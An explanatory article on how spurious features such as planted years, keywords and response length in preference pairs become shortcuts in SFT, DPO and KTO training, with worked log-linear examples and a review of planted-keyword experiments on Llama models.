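# How spurious features in preference pairs become shortcuts that language models learn

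## How preference pairs train a model, and what makes a feature spurious

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a vast amount of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it a dependable assistant. In the next stage, post-training, developers adjust the model on much smaller sets of examples until it answers questions and follows instructions the way they want.

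Many of those examples are preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (preferred) and the other rejected (dispreferred). The label can come from a person, from a second language model acting as judge, or from a rule of thumb. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3, a large model wrote every chosen response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response. In every case, the label records which response was chosen but not why. If the chosen responses also share a trait unrelated to quality, a model can fit the labels by learning that trait.

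Developers still routinely train models on preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the model's developers, describes a three-stage recipe whose second stage trains on preference pairs. It found that the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, produced larger gains when it followed the preference stage than when the developers skipped that stage. Commercial laboratories publish less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training material. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection". Neither document explains how the company builds its pairs.

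### Three ways to learn from labelled responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train a model on preference pairs. Developers discard the rejected responses and train the model to give each successive token of the chosen ones a higher probability. The model learns to reproduce the chosen responses without comparing them with the rejected ones.

A second route goes through a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the construction: take a model that has been through SFT, remove its last layer, and train what is left to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Nobody tells the network what the numbers should be. It has only comparisons to go on, and the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model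 of contests, turns scores into predictions about comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r$ the score. The left-hand side is the probability that $y_c$ wins the comparison. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, which the function $\sigma$ maps to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points for $y_c$ gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$ over all the pairs.

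In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of it from before this stage, because the scores are reliable only for text similar to the reward model's training data.

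Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate network. The reinforcement learning step maximises the average reward minus a constant $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model, and that problem has a known best solution. The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rearranged, the same equation expresses the reward through the probabilities: $r$ equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new probability and the old, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), here for a single pair:

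$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the reference model. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is $\beta$ times a log ratio. This is the implicit reward for one of the two responses, so the DPO-trained model also serves as its own reward model.

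Before training, the model and its reference assign the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1, both logs are 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, on every pair. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap in implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The formula has no term for correctness, so any change to the model that widens the gap lowers the loss, whichever difference between the two responses causes it.

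Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, so *n* preference pairs become 2*n* separate examples. KTO keeps DPO's implicit reward but compares it with a baseline, roughly the average implicit reward of the model's own outputs, instead of with a rival response. Training pushes desirable responses above the baseline and undesirable ones below it. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, although each example carries less information. DPO is still better known. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) attribute its continued use to its low cost and good results on tasks where no program can check the answer.

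### A bridge, a name and a year

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) studies the problem by planting irrelevant features in training data. Its illustration is a stray date, such as 1947, that appears in correct answers but never in wrong ones. In a similar, invented example, a prompt asks who designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol. The chosen response reads "Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it, and it opened in 1864." The rejected response reads "Thomas Telford designed it." The annotator preferred the first response because Brunel is the right name, but the label fits the rules "be correct" and "mention a year" equally well. If every pair in the training set looks like this one, collecting more of them won't show which rule the model will follow.

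Correctness is the intended criterion, the quality that developers want the model to learn from the labels. The year is a spurious feature, a trait that correlates with the chosen label in training but does not make a response better. It becomes a shortcut if the trained model relies on it and therefore behaves wrongly when the year no longer predicts correctness.

Researchers first studied shortcuts in classifiers of images and text. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many of the cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, including a network that recognised cows on grass but failed on cows elsewhere, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify hospitals from marks such as a metal token on the X-ray. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the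 other two corners. The network learned position instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. Shape and position predicted the label equally well in the training pictures, so only pictures with a different layout could show which one the network had learned.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the task. For example, a year in a response isn't spurious when the prompt asks when a bridge opened, because the year is the answer. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used the textbook statistical definition, a correlation without a causal link. Far more judged a correlation by whether it would hold on new data (126 papers) or was relevant to the task (104). They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property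 of the data and mostly reflects what a developer or user intends.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use a stricter definition. They assume that changing only the spurious features of a response does not change human preferences. This assumption is simple enough for proofs, but real annotators may well prefer an answer that mentions a year because it looks informed, and then the year does help to produce the label. Moya and colleagues allow that such features can sway annotators, but call them spurious because they should not influence the model. A developer whose users enjoy some history might define spurious features differently, and has to settle the definition before measuring anything.

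### How far one feature gives the label away

Once a developer has settled which features are spurious, there is a simple measure of how closely each one tracks the label. Curci and colleagues define it for any feature that a response either has or lacks; separation accuracy is a convenient name for it:

$$\text{separation accuracy} = P(\text{chosen has it, rejected lacks it}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P(\text{both have it, or neither does})$$

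Imagine someone who must guess which response is the chosen one and may check only whether each contains a year. They pick the response with the year, and toss a coin when the two are tied. Separation accuracy is the share of pairs they get right. If the year separates 90% of the pairs and the other 10% are ties, the result is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. If it separates 10% and the rest are ties, the result is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. (Should the feature go mostly with the rejected responses, one measures its absence instead, so the reported figure never drops below 0.5.)

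Separation accuracy is 0.5 when years appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses, even if they are common in both. A score of 0.55 can still come from a consistent pattern. In the example just given, whenever only one response in a pair mentions a year, it is the chosen one. In a second data set, every pair might have a year in exactly one response, which is the chosen one 55% of the time. Separation accuracy is again 0.55, but 45 of every 100 pairs now count against the rule "mention a year". The two data sets could train quite different models, so it helps to know the share of ties as well as the score.

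### Predicting, using and doing harm

Three claims about spurious features need separate tests: that a feature predicts the label, that a model uses it, and that its use does harm. People who discuss spurious features often conflate these claims.

How well a feature predicts the chosen response depends only on the preference pairs, not on any model trained on them, so it can be measured by counting. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference data sets in which the longer response is the chosen one 56% to 63% of the time. Leaving ties aside, that range is the separation accuracy of length.

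How well a feature predicts the label is a poor guide to whether a trained model uses it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial classification data with two features and varied how well each predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. In one setting, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was much stronger in the input, and the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. The researchers used that baseline because even the best possible classifier gives some weight to the weaker of two correlated features. The experiments used small networks and image classifiers, so they give reason for caution about language models but don't measure how those models behave.

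To show that a reward model uses a feature, one has to change that feature alone and see whether the score changes. For example, one could delete "and it opened in 1864" from the Brunel answer and leave the rest as it was. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without years doesn't show this, because the two groups may differ in other ways, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If negative film reviews in a test set also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will seem to penalise negativity, even if it is insensitive to sentiment.

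Editing thousands of responses by hand is impractical, so Reber and colleagues use a language model to rewrite them. The model also tends to fix other things, such as typos. They therefore rewrite each response twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions, since both have been through the same tidying. This correctly measures the attribute's effect on the score if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the attribute. For a DPO-trained model, the score is the implicit reward.

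Whether a spurious feature does harm depends on where the model is used. A reversed test checks for this harm by pairing the feature with the worse response, as when the correct answer "Brunel designed it" is set against the longer but wrong "Telford designed it, and it opened in 1864." RM-Bench, a public benchmark for reward models, applies this test to style. A language model rewrote each response in plainer styles to give three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and the benchmark pairs every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a standard preference data set and scored it on three groups of these pairs. It picked the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response was more elaborate, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect response was more elaborate, where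 random guessing would give 50%. The underlying answers are the same in all three groups, so style is the obvious explanation for the 45-point spread, though shortening a response may also have removed some of its substance.

Moya and colleagues show mathematically that relying on a spurious feature hurts a model's performance at deployment only if the feature's statistics differ from those in training, and differ in the harmful direction. For example, a model that relies on mentions of years will appear to perform very well as long as the right answers keep mentioning them.

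## Why the training loss favours a feature that separates the pairs

Many different changes to a model would lower the DPO loss by widening the gap in implicit reward, and nobody can derive mathematically which of them a network with billions of parameters will make. Researchers therefore start with a much simpler model that they can solve, and then ask how far the results apply to large networks.

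### DPO as logistic regression

Moya and colleagues use what statisticians call a log-linear policy. A list of numbers, $\phi(x, y)$, describes each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. One number might be 1 if the response mentions a year and 0 if it doesn't, and another might grade its correctness. The model has one adjustable weight per feature, and the weights $\theta$ turn the list into a probability:

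$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x, y))}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

The dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results". $Z_\theta(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. Like the prompt term in the derivation of DPO, it cancels. The loss for a single pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\, w \cdot \Delta), \qquad w = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \Delta = \phi(x, y_c) - \phi(x, y_r)$$

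where $w$ is the change in the weights since preference training began and $\Delta$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The quantity $\beta\, w \cdot \Delta$ is the margin, the lead in implicit reward that the model gives the chosen response. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences. Besides discouraging drift from the reference model, $\beta$ also scales the margin, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. With a smaller $\beta$, the weights must move further to reach the same margin.

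The loss depends only on the differences between the two answers' features. If both answers about the Clifton bridge mention a year, the year's entry in $\Delta$ is zero, so the pair does not affect the year's weight.

Each pair moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\beta\,(1 - \sigma(\text{margin}))\,\Delta$. Before training, every margin is zero, so the factor in brackets is one half and the first step is proportional to the mean of $\Delta$ across pairs. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, that mean equals twice the separation accuracy minus one. A separation accuracy of 0.95 gives a mean difference of 0.90, and 0.55 gives 0.10. Any feature that goes with the chosen label more often than not therefore gains weight at the first step.

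The first step doesn't determine the final weight. It is the same for the two earlier data sets in which mentions of a year had a separation accuracy of 0.55, although one had no counterexamples and the other had 45%. With $\beta$ at 1 and the year as the only feature, however, the counterexamples limit the best weight to $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. Without them, the weight can grow for as long as training continues.

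### Example A: a keyword that fits every label

This example compares a keyword with the intended criterion, with $\beta = 1$. The keyword appears in every chosen response and in no rejected one, so its difference is +1 in every pair. The criterion agrees with the label in 80% of pairs (difference +1) and disagrees in the other 20% (difference −1), as it would if annotators picked the worse answer one time in five.

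Without the keyword, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better answer an 80% chance of being the chosen one. That requires $\sigma(w_c) = 0.8$, so the criterion's weight $w_c$ settles at $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With the keyword, whose weight is $w_k$, the average loss is

$$0.8 \log\big(1 + e^{-(w_k + w_c)}\big) + 0.2 \log\big(1 + e^{-(w_k - w_c)}\big)$$

Raising $w_k$ lowers both terms, whatever its value, so the keyword's weight has no best value and grows without limit. Once it is large, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is almost the same as $e^{-m}$, and the loss is close to

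$$e^{-w_k}\big(0.8\, e^{-w_c} + 0.2\, e^{w_c}\big)$$

The expression in brackets is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at $e^{2w_c} = 4$. The criterion's weight therefore settles at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, half of what it was without the keyword.

If neither answer contains the keyword, the model still follows the criterion, but it gives the better answer a 67% chance instead of 80%. A test that records only which answer scores higher would miss this change, because the better answer still scores higher. If only the worse answer contains the keyword, the ranking can reverse. With a weight of 3 on the keyword and 0.69 on the criterion, the model gives the better answer a chance of about 9%.

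In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved how such weights grow when the data are linearly separable, which here means that some choice of weights gives every pair a positive margin. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the weights equal $\hat{w} \log t$ plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all. Here $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution, the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. In example A, $\hat{w}$ is 1 for the keyword and 0 for the criterion, and the 0.69 is part of the remainder, so the criterion's share of the total weight approaches zero as training continues.

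Training approaches that limit very slowly, because going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles $\log t$. Preference training often lasts only one or two passes through the data, so the early steps matter more than the limit. In example A, the first step moves the criterion's weight 0.6 times as far as the keyword's.

The halving also depends on having no counterexamples. Suppose that in one pair out of a hundred the keyword is in the rejected response, regardless of which answer is better. The best weights are then $\ln 99$, or 4.60, for the keyword and $\ln 4$, or 1.39, for the criterion. Given enough data and training, the criterion regains its full weight. The model would still prefer the worse answer whenever the two conflict, because the keyword's weight is much larger.

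### Example B: two features that fit equally well

In example A, the keyword predicted labels that the criterion predicted incorrectly, so even an ideal statistician would have used it. In example B, the keyword loses this advantage because both features favour the chosen response in every pair. The criterion's difference is 1 and the keyword's is $a$, where a larger $a$ means a stronger keyword signal in the model's features.

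Every pair has the same $\Delta$, namely $(a, 1)$, so every step of gradient descent from zero moves the two weights in the ratio $a$ to 1. If the criterion's weight is $s$, the keyword's is $as$. The criterion then contributes $s$ to the margin and the keyword contributes $as \times a = a^2 s$, which makes the keyword's share

$$\frac{a^2}{1 + a^2}$$

That is 50% when the two signals are equally strong, 80% when the keyword signal is twice as strong, and 90% when it is three times as strong. The signal's strength counts twice because it makes the weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight. When the two features conflict, the model follows the keyword for any $a$ above 1.

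The criterion alone would have fitted every label, so fitting them doesn't require dividing the margin this way. But the keyword greatly reduces the criterion's weight. Suppose training stops when the margin reaches 4, where the loss is about 0.02. Without the keyword, the criterion's weight would be 4, and the model would give the better answer a 98% chance. With a keyword at $a = 3$, the criterion's weight is only 0.4, and on a pair without the keyword the model gives the better answer a 60% chance.

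The exact share depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with some version of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In example B this makes both weights grow at the same speed, so the keyword's share becomes $a/(1 + a)$, or 75% at $a = 3$. This fits a general result in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024). Adam tends towards the solution with the largest margin for a given cap on the size of the largest weight, whereas plain gradient descent tends towards the one with the largest margin for a given cap on the sum of squared weights. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which this difference disappears when Adam processes one example at a time. The 90% is therefore not a forecast, although the stronger signal in example B gets the larger share with either optimiser.

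### Why an easily read feature wins

Hermann and colleagues use the term "availability" for the property that $a$ represents, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. They varied it by amplification, which enlarges or repeats a feature's signal, and by nesting, which puts a feature under layers of nonlinear transformation that the network has to undo. A year in a response is easy to find because it appears in the text. To detect that Brunel, not Telford, designed the Clifton bridge, a model has to connect the response with knowledge about the world.

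When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks in these experiments relied more on the more available one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, showed the same bias when it labelled pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label. It relied more on the colour of the larger shape, and when the difference in size was big enough, it did so even if the smaller shape's colour was the more reliable predictor.

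Linear models showed almost no such bias, and Hermann and colleagues proved a version of that result. It differs from example B because the data differ. In their experiments the two classes overlapped, so the loss had one best solution, and tripling a feature's signal only cut its best weight to a third. In example B, countless combinations of weights fit every label, and the one the model learns depends on the path training takes from its starting point. For networks with a nonlinear layer, Hermann and colleagues proved, using several simplifying approximations, that the more available of two equally predictive features always has the greater influence.

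Availability and predictive power may be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in trained networks and found that this availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label.

An available feature also slows the learning of other features, an effect called gradient starvation. As the margin on a pair grows, the factor $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$ in its gradient shrinks, from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 at a margin of 4, whichever feature produced the margin. Once the keyword has produced a large margin, the pair contributes very little to the update of any weight, including the criterion's.

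*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this effect with a small network trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After the researchers shifted the points slightly to open a narrow straight gap, the network learned to use the horizontal coordinate and ignore the vertical one. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a switch to Adam made no difference. The paper also proves that, in networks that behave like linear models, strengthening the stronger of two coupled features reduces the final response to the weaker one. Starvation can be useful if the dominant feature remains reliable, because ignoring weaker features can protect a network from fitting noise.

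A model can learn to rely on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong even when another feature is always right. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each example had one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but had ten times the signal, and 298 features of pure noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions through their noise.

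The max-margin result helps to explain this. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) observes that memorising a few exceptions takes much smaller weights than memorising a whole data set. A model that handles the majority with a strong shortcut and the rest by other means can therefore have smaller weights overall than one that avoids the shortcut. Puli and colleagues also proved that, with more examples than features, a model with the same margin on every example would have to rely on the accurate feature alone. The logistic loss doesn't push margins to be equal, because increasing any margin always lowers the loss. Long responses differ in many incidental ways that a language model could use to memorise exceptions, although these experiments don't show how much it would use them.

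### Faster learning of distinguishable preferences

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) provides evidence from language models. Im and Li showed the open model Llama-2-7B statements that either fitted or contradicted a persona, such as being agreeable or subscribing to Buddhism, and asked whether it would say each one. They then used DPO to train it to answer "Yes" to the 500 statements that fitted and "No" to the 500 that didn't. They define preference distinguishability as the distance between the average internal representations of the two groups of statements.

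For training that changes only the model's last layer, they proved an upper bound on how fast the weights can change, which rises with distinguishability. They also proved that the first DPO step on a mixture of personas is proportional to the average of the personas' mean differences, much as in the log-linear model. In the experiments, the loss fell faster for more distinguishable personas. When the model learned two personas together, the one better aligned with that average generally improved faster, and a bigger gap in alignment led to a bigger gap in speed. The pattern held when training updated all of the model's parameters, and also on a second model, Mistral-7B.

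These results support the claim that DPO learns well-separated distinctions first. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because distinguishability here is a property of prompts, whereas a spurious feature in preference pairs is a difference between responses. Each persona also had its own statements, so there was never a case where two features could each explain the same label.

### Two channels for spurious weight

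Moya and colleagues tackle that competition directly. To get a formula, they assume that margins stay small, so that $1 - \sigma(m)$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{m}{4}$. The condition for the lowest loss then becomes a set of linear equations. For one criterion feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the solution for the spurious weight is

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{C_{cc}\,\mu_s - C_{cs}\,\mu_c}{C_{cc}\,C_{ss} - C_{cs}^2}$$

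Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ are the mean differences in the two features, $C_{ss}$ and $C_{cc}$ are the mean squared differences, and $C_{cs}$ is the mean product of the two differences. Moya and colleagues solve the same equations for any number of features. Their theorem on spurious learning states that, apart from exact coincidences, the spurious weight is nonzero if either $\mu_s$ or $C_{cs}$ is nonzero.

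When $\mu_s$ is nonzero, the feature appears either more often or less often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. This is called mean spurious bias, and separation accuracy measures it. A nonzero $C_{cs}$ leads to causal-spurious leakage, which can happen even when the feature is equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

A small example shows how leakage works. Every pair has the keyword in exactly one response, which is the chosen one in half the pairs, so the keyword's separation accuracy is 0.5. The chosen response is better than the rejected one by 2 units when it has the keyword and by 1 unit when it doesn't. With $\beta$ at 1, the criterion's weight is 1.33 and the keyword's is −0.67. The negative weight lowers the margin for pairs with the 2-unit gap and raises it for pairs with the 1-unit gap, so every pair has a margin of 2. The max-margin solution for these data has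 weights in the same ratio, so the effect doesn't come from the approximation. Given two equally good answers, a model with these weights would prefer the one without the keyword. A feature can therefore get a nonzero weight even if it appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses.

One important coincidence that the theorem sets aside occurs when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with a score that is a weighted sum of the criterion features alone. Logistic regression with unlimited data then recovers that score and gives spurious features a weight of zero, however strongly they correlate with the criterion. In the small-margin limit, the two channels cancel. So correlation with quality produces a shortcut only if something else goes wrong. The feature may predict labels that the criterion doesn't, as in example A, or the labels may follow the criterion so consistently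 that many combinations of weights fit them all, as in example B and the leakage example.

### Why more pairs of the same kind don't help

Doubling the number of pairs in example A doesn't change the proportions, so the best weights stay the same. Moya and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about deployment. They show that a trained model falls short of the best possible model for the conditions in which people use it by at most the sum of two terms.

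The estimation term comes from having a limited sample. Leaving regularisation aside, it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as much data halves it. The shift term comes from the difference between training and deployment, and the number of pairs doesn't appear in it. If the criterion's mean difference stays the same, moving from training to deployment changes the average log-probability that the model assigns to the right preference by approximately

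$$\frac{\beta}{2}\, w_s \big(\mu_s^{\text{deployment}} - \mu_s^{\text{training}}\big)$$

For example, if a keyword's mean difference flips from +0.2 to −0.2, the change is $-0.2\,\beta w_s$. More training pairs from the same source would only make the estimate of $w_s$ more precise. Developers need pairs with different statistics to reduce $w_s$, so Moya and colleagues propose adding randomly labelled pairs of equally good responses.

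The theorem assumes that deployment data does not differ too much from training data, and it keeps the earlier assumption that margins are small. It applies to how models rank given pairs, not to what they write.

### Where the small-margin formula fails

That assumption is weakest when a feature separates the pairs well. Moya and colleagues note that the straight-line approximation to $\sigma$ is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. Beyond that it soon becomes useless. The table shows the effect for a single feature that appears in exactly one response of every pair, with $\beta = 1$.

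| Separation accuracy | Mean difference | Best weight, exact loss | Best weight, small-margin formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.94 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | no limit | 2.00 |

The formula is nearly exact at 0.63, the top of the range for response length in the open data sets mentioned earlier. It gives far too small a weight at 0.95, and at 1.00 it gives a finite weight even though no finite weight minimises the loss.

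With two features, the error can change the conclusion. In example A, the formula gives the keyword a weight of 2 and the criterion a weight of zero, whereas the exact loss leaves the criterion with half its original weight. The two differ because the approximation turns logistic regression into a least-squares fit with a target margin of 2 on every pair. The keyword alone achieves that margin on every pair, so the fit gives the criterion no weight. The formula therefore suggests that a perfect keyword reduces the criterion's weight to zero, which is false even in this simple model.

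Moya and colleagues present the formula as a local result. In their experiments with linear models, when margins grew too large for the formula, adding second-order terms made the theory match the measurements again. They also found that a neural network and a small language model relied on spurious features in conditions where the formula no longer applies.

### What a linear model can show about a large network

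In example B, the keyword accounts for most of the linear model's margin even though the labels contain no mistakes, the criterion is available as a ready-made feature, and the optimiser works perfectly. A shortcut therefore doesn't require careless annotators, a model too small to represent the criterion, or a failure of training. A larger network trained on the same pairs minimises the same loss, so size alone doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the shortcut.

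The analysis cannot supply the numbers for a real network, because the log-linear model takes its features as given, while a network's features can change as it learns. Im and Li found that DPO on all of a model's parameters moved the representations of the two groups of statements further apart. The proof in *Gradient Starvation* relies on a theory in which very wide networks, whose parameters barely move during training, behave like linear models with fixed features. Researchers have to measure whether a particular run of preference training stays within that regime.

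The linear model also predicts that an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model will learn the same shortcut, because with fixed features they solve the same regression. But in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that in real networks, implicit rewards like DPO's depend more on the specific tokens in a response than explicit rewards do.

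A language model that learns to rank responses with a keyword higher will not necessarily write the keyword more often. A log-linear policy would. A keyword weight of 3 raises the probability of a response with the keyword about 20-fold relative to an otherwise identical response without it. But a real language model produces text one token at a time, using parameters that all its responses share. It can widen the margin on its training pairs mainly by making the rejected responses less likely, without using the keyword more often.

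Nobody knows the value of $a$ in advance. It depends on how strongly the pretrained network already represents the keyword and the criterion, and it could be below 1 if the network has a clear internal signal for correctness. The argument of example B then applies in reverse, and the criterion takes the larger share. Finding out which feature dominates in a given language model requires experiments that deliberately plant a keyword.

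## Experiments with planted keywords, dates and sentence endings

Shuieh and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, published such an experiment in 2025. They planted keywords, dates, sentence endings and several other patterns in training data, trained Llama models on it, and measured how often the models answered correctly. They used the stray 1947 to illustrate what could go wrong, but according to the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix, models trained on data full of planted dates answered about as well as models trained on data with few of them.

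### Three tasks, nine data sets

Shuieh and colleagues started with three models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. All were "instruct" versions, which Meta had already post-trained. The researchers built nine data sets and made two versions of each, one with the planted pattern in 10% of the data and one with it in 90%. They trained each model on each version with SFT, DPO and KTO separately, which produced 162 trained models (3 × 9 × 2 × 3). The test prompts covered a wider range than the training data.

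Six of the data sets have what the paper calls feature ambiguity. In an affected pair, the chosen response contains a token or pattern that correctness doesn't require, and the rejected response lacks it, so the feature alone identifies the chosen response in these pairs. The other three data sets have distributional narrowness, meaning that the correct responses cover only a small part of the task. For example, if every arithmetic problem in training has an answer between 1 and 5, a model might learn to guess small numbers.

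The paper doesn't describe the pairs that lack the planted pattern. If they are ties, a planted feature has a separation accuracy of 0.55 in the 10% version and 0.95 in the 90% version.

For the document task, the model reads a passage and answers a question about it. The material comes from a collection that Choi, He and colleagues (2018) introduced in *QuAC*. One crowd worker asked questions about a section of a Wikipedia article without seeing the text, and another answered by selecting a short excerpt or marking the question as unanswerable. Shuieh and colleagues made four data sets from it:

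- The correct answers contain a keyword, such as "answer" or "was".
- The correct answers contain a date.
- The correct answers come only from the last 70% of the passage.
- The chosen answer is always "no answer". This is the narrow data set of the four.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the trained models' answers were correct.

The arithmetic task uses GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one data set, the correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in". In the narrow data set, every correct answer lies between 1 and 5. In one published example, Janessa has 20 baseball cards left, and the prompt then asks the model to divide the result by 20, which brings the final answer down to 1.

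In the instruction task, the model must write text that obeys stated constraints, in the style of the *COLLIE* benchmark (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Two data sets require every sentence to end with a special word and add a second constraint, either a limit on sentence length or a banned word. The narrow data set restricts correct responses to a vocabulary of three words. Simple rules check the answers in both the arithmetic and the instruction task.

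### Accuracy at 10% and 90%

The table shows the mean accuracy of the three models when 10% of the data contains the pattern and when 90% does.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: keyword | 0.466 → 0.469 | 0.311 → 0.306 | 0.305 → 0.307 |
| Documents: date | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.304 → 0.317 | 0.311 → 0.302 |
| Documents: evidence late in the passage | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.302 → 0.290 | 0.305 → 0.301 |
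| Documents: always "no answer" (narrow) | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.307 → 0.200 | 0.309 → 0.284 |
| Arithmetic: keyword | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 0.775 → 0.781 |
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 (narrow) | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.800 → 0.751 | 0.787 → 0.779 |
| Instructions: sentence length and ending | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.039 → 0.042 |
| Instructions: banned word and ending | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.006 | 0.119 → 0.133 |
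| Instructions: three-word vocabulary (narrow) | 0.385 → 0.329 | 0.384 → 0.399 | 0.401 → 0.371 |

Planted dates and keywords generally did not lower accuracy. Across the three data sets that contain them, accuracy rose in seven of the nine comparisons between 10% and 90% and fell by less than one percentage point in the other two. Shuieh and colleagues say a model might learn the rule "Answers with years are more likely correct", but none of their measurements show that any of their models learned it.

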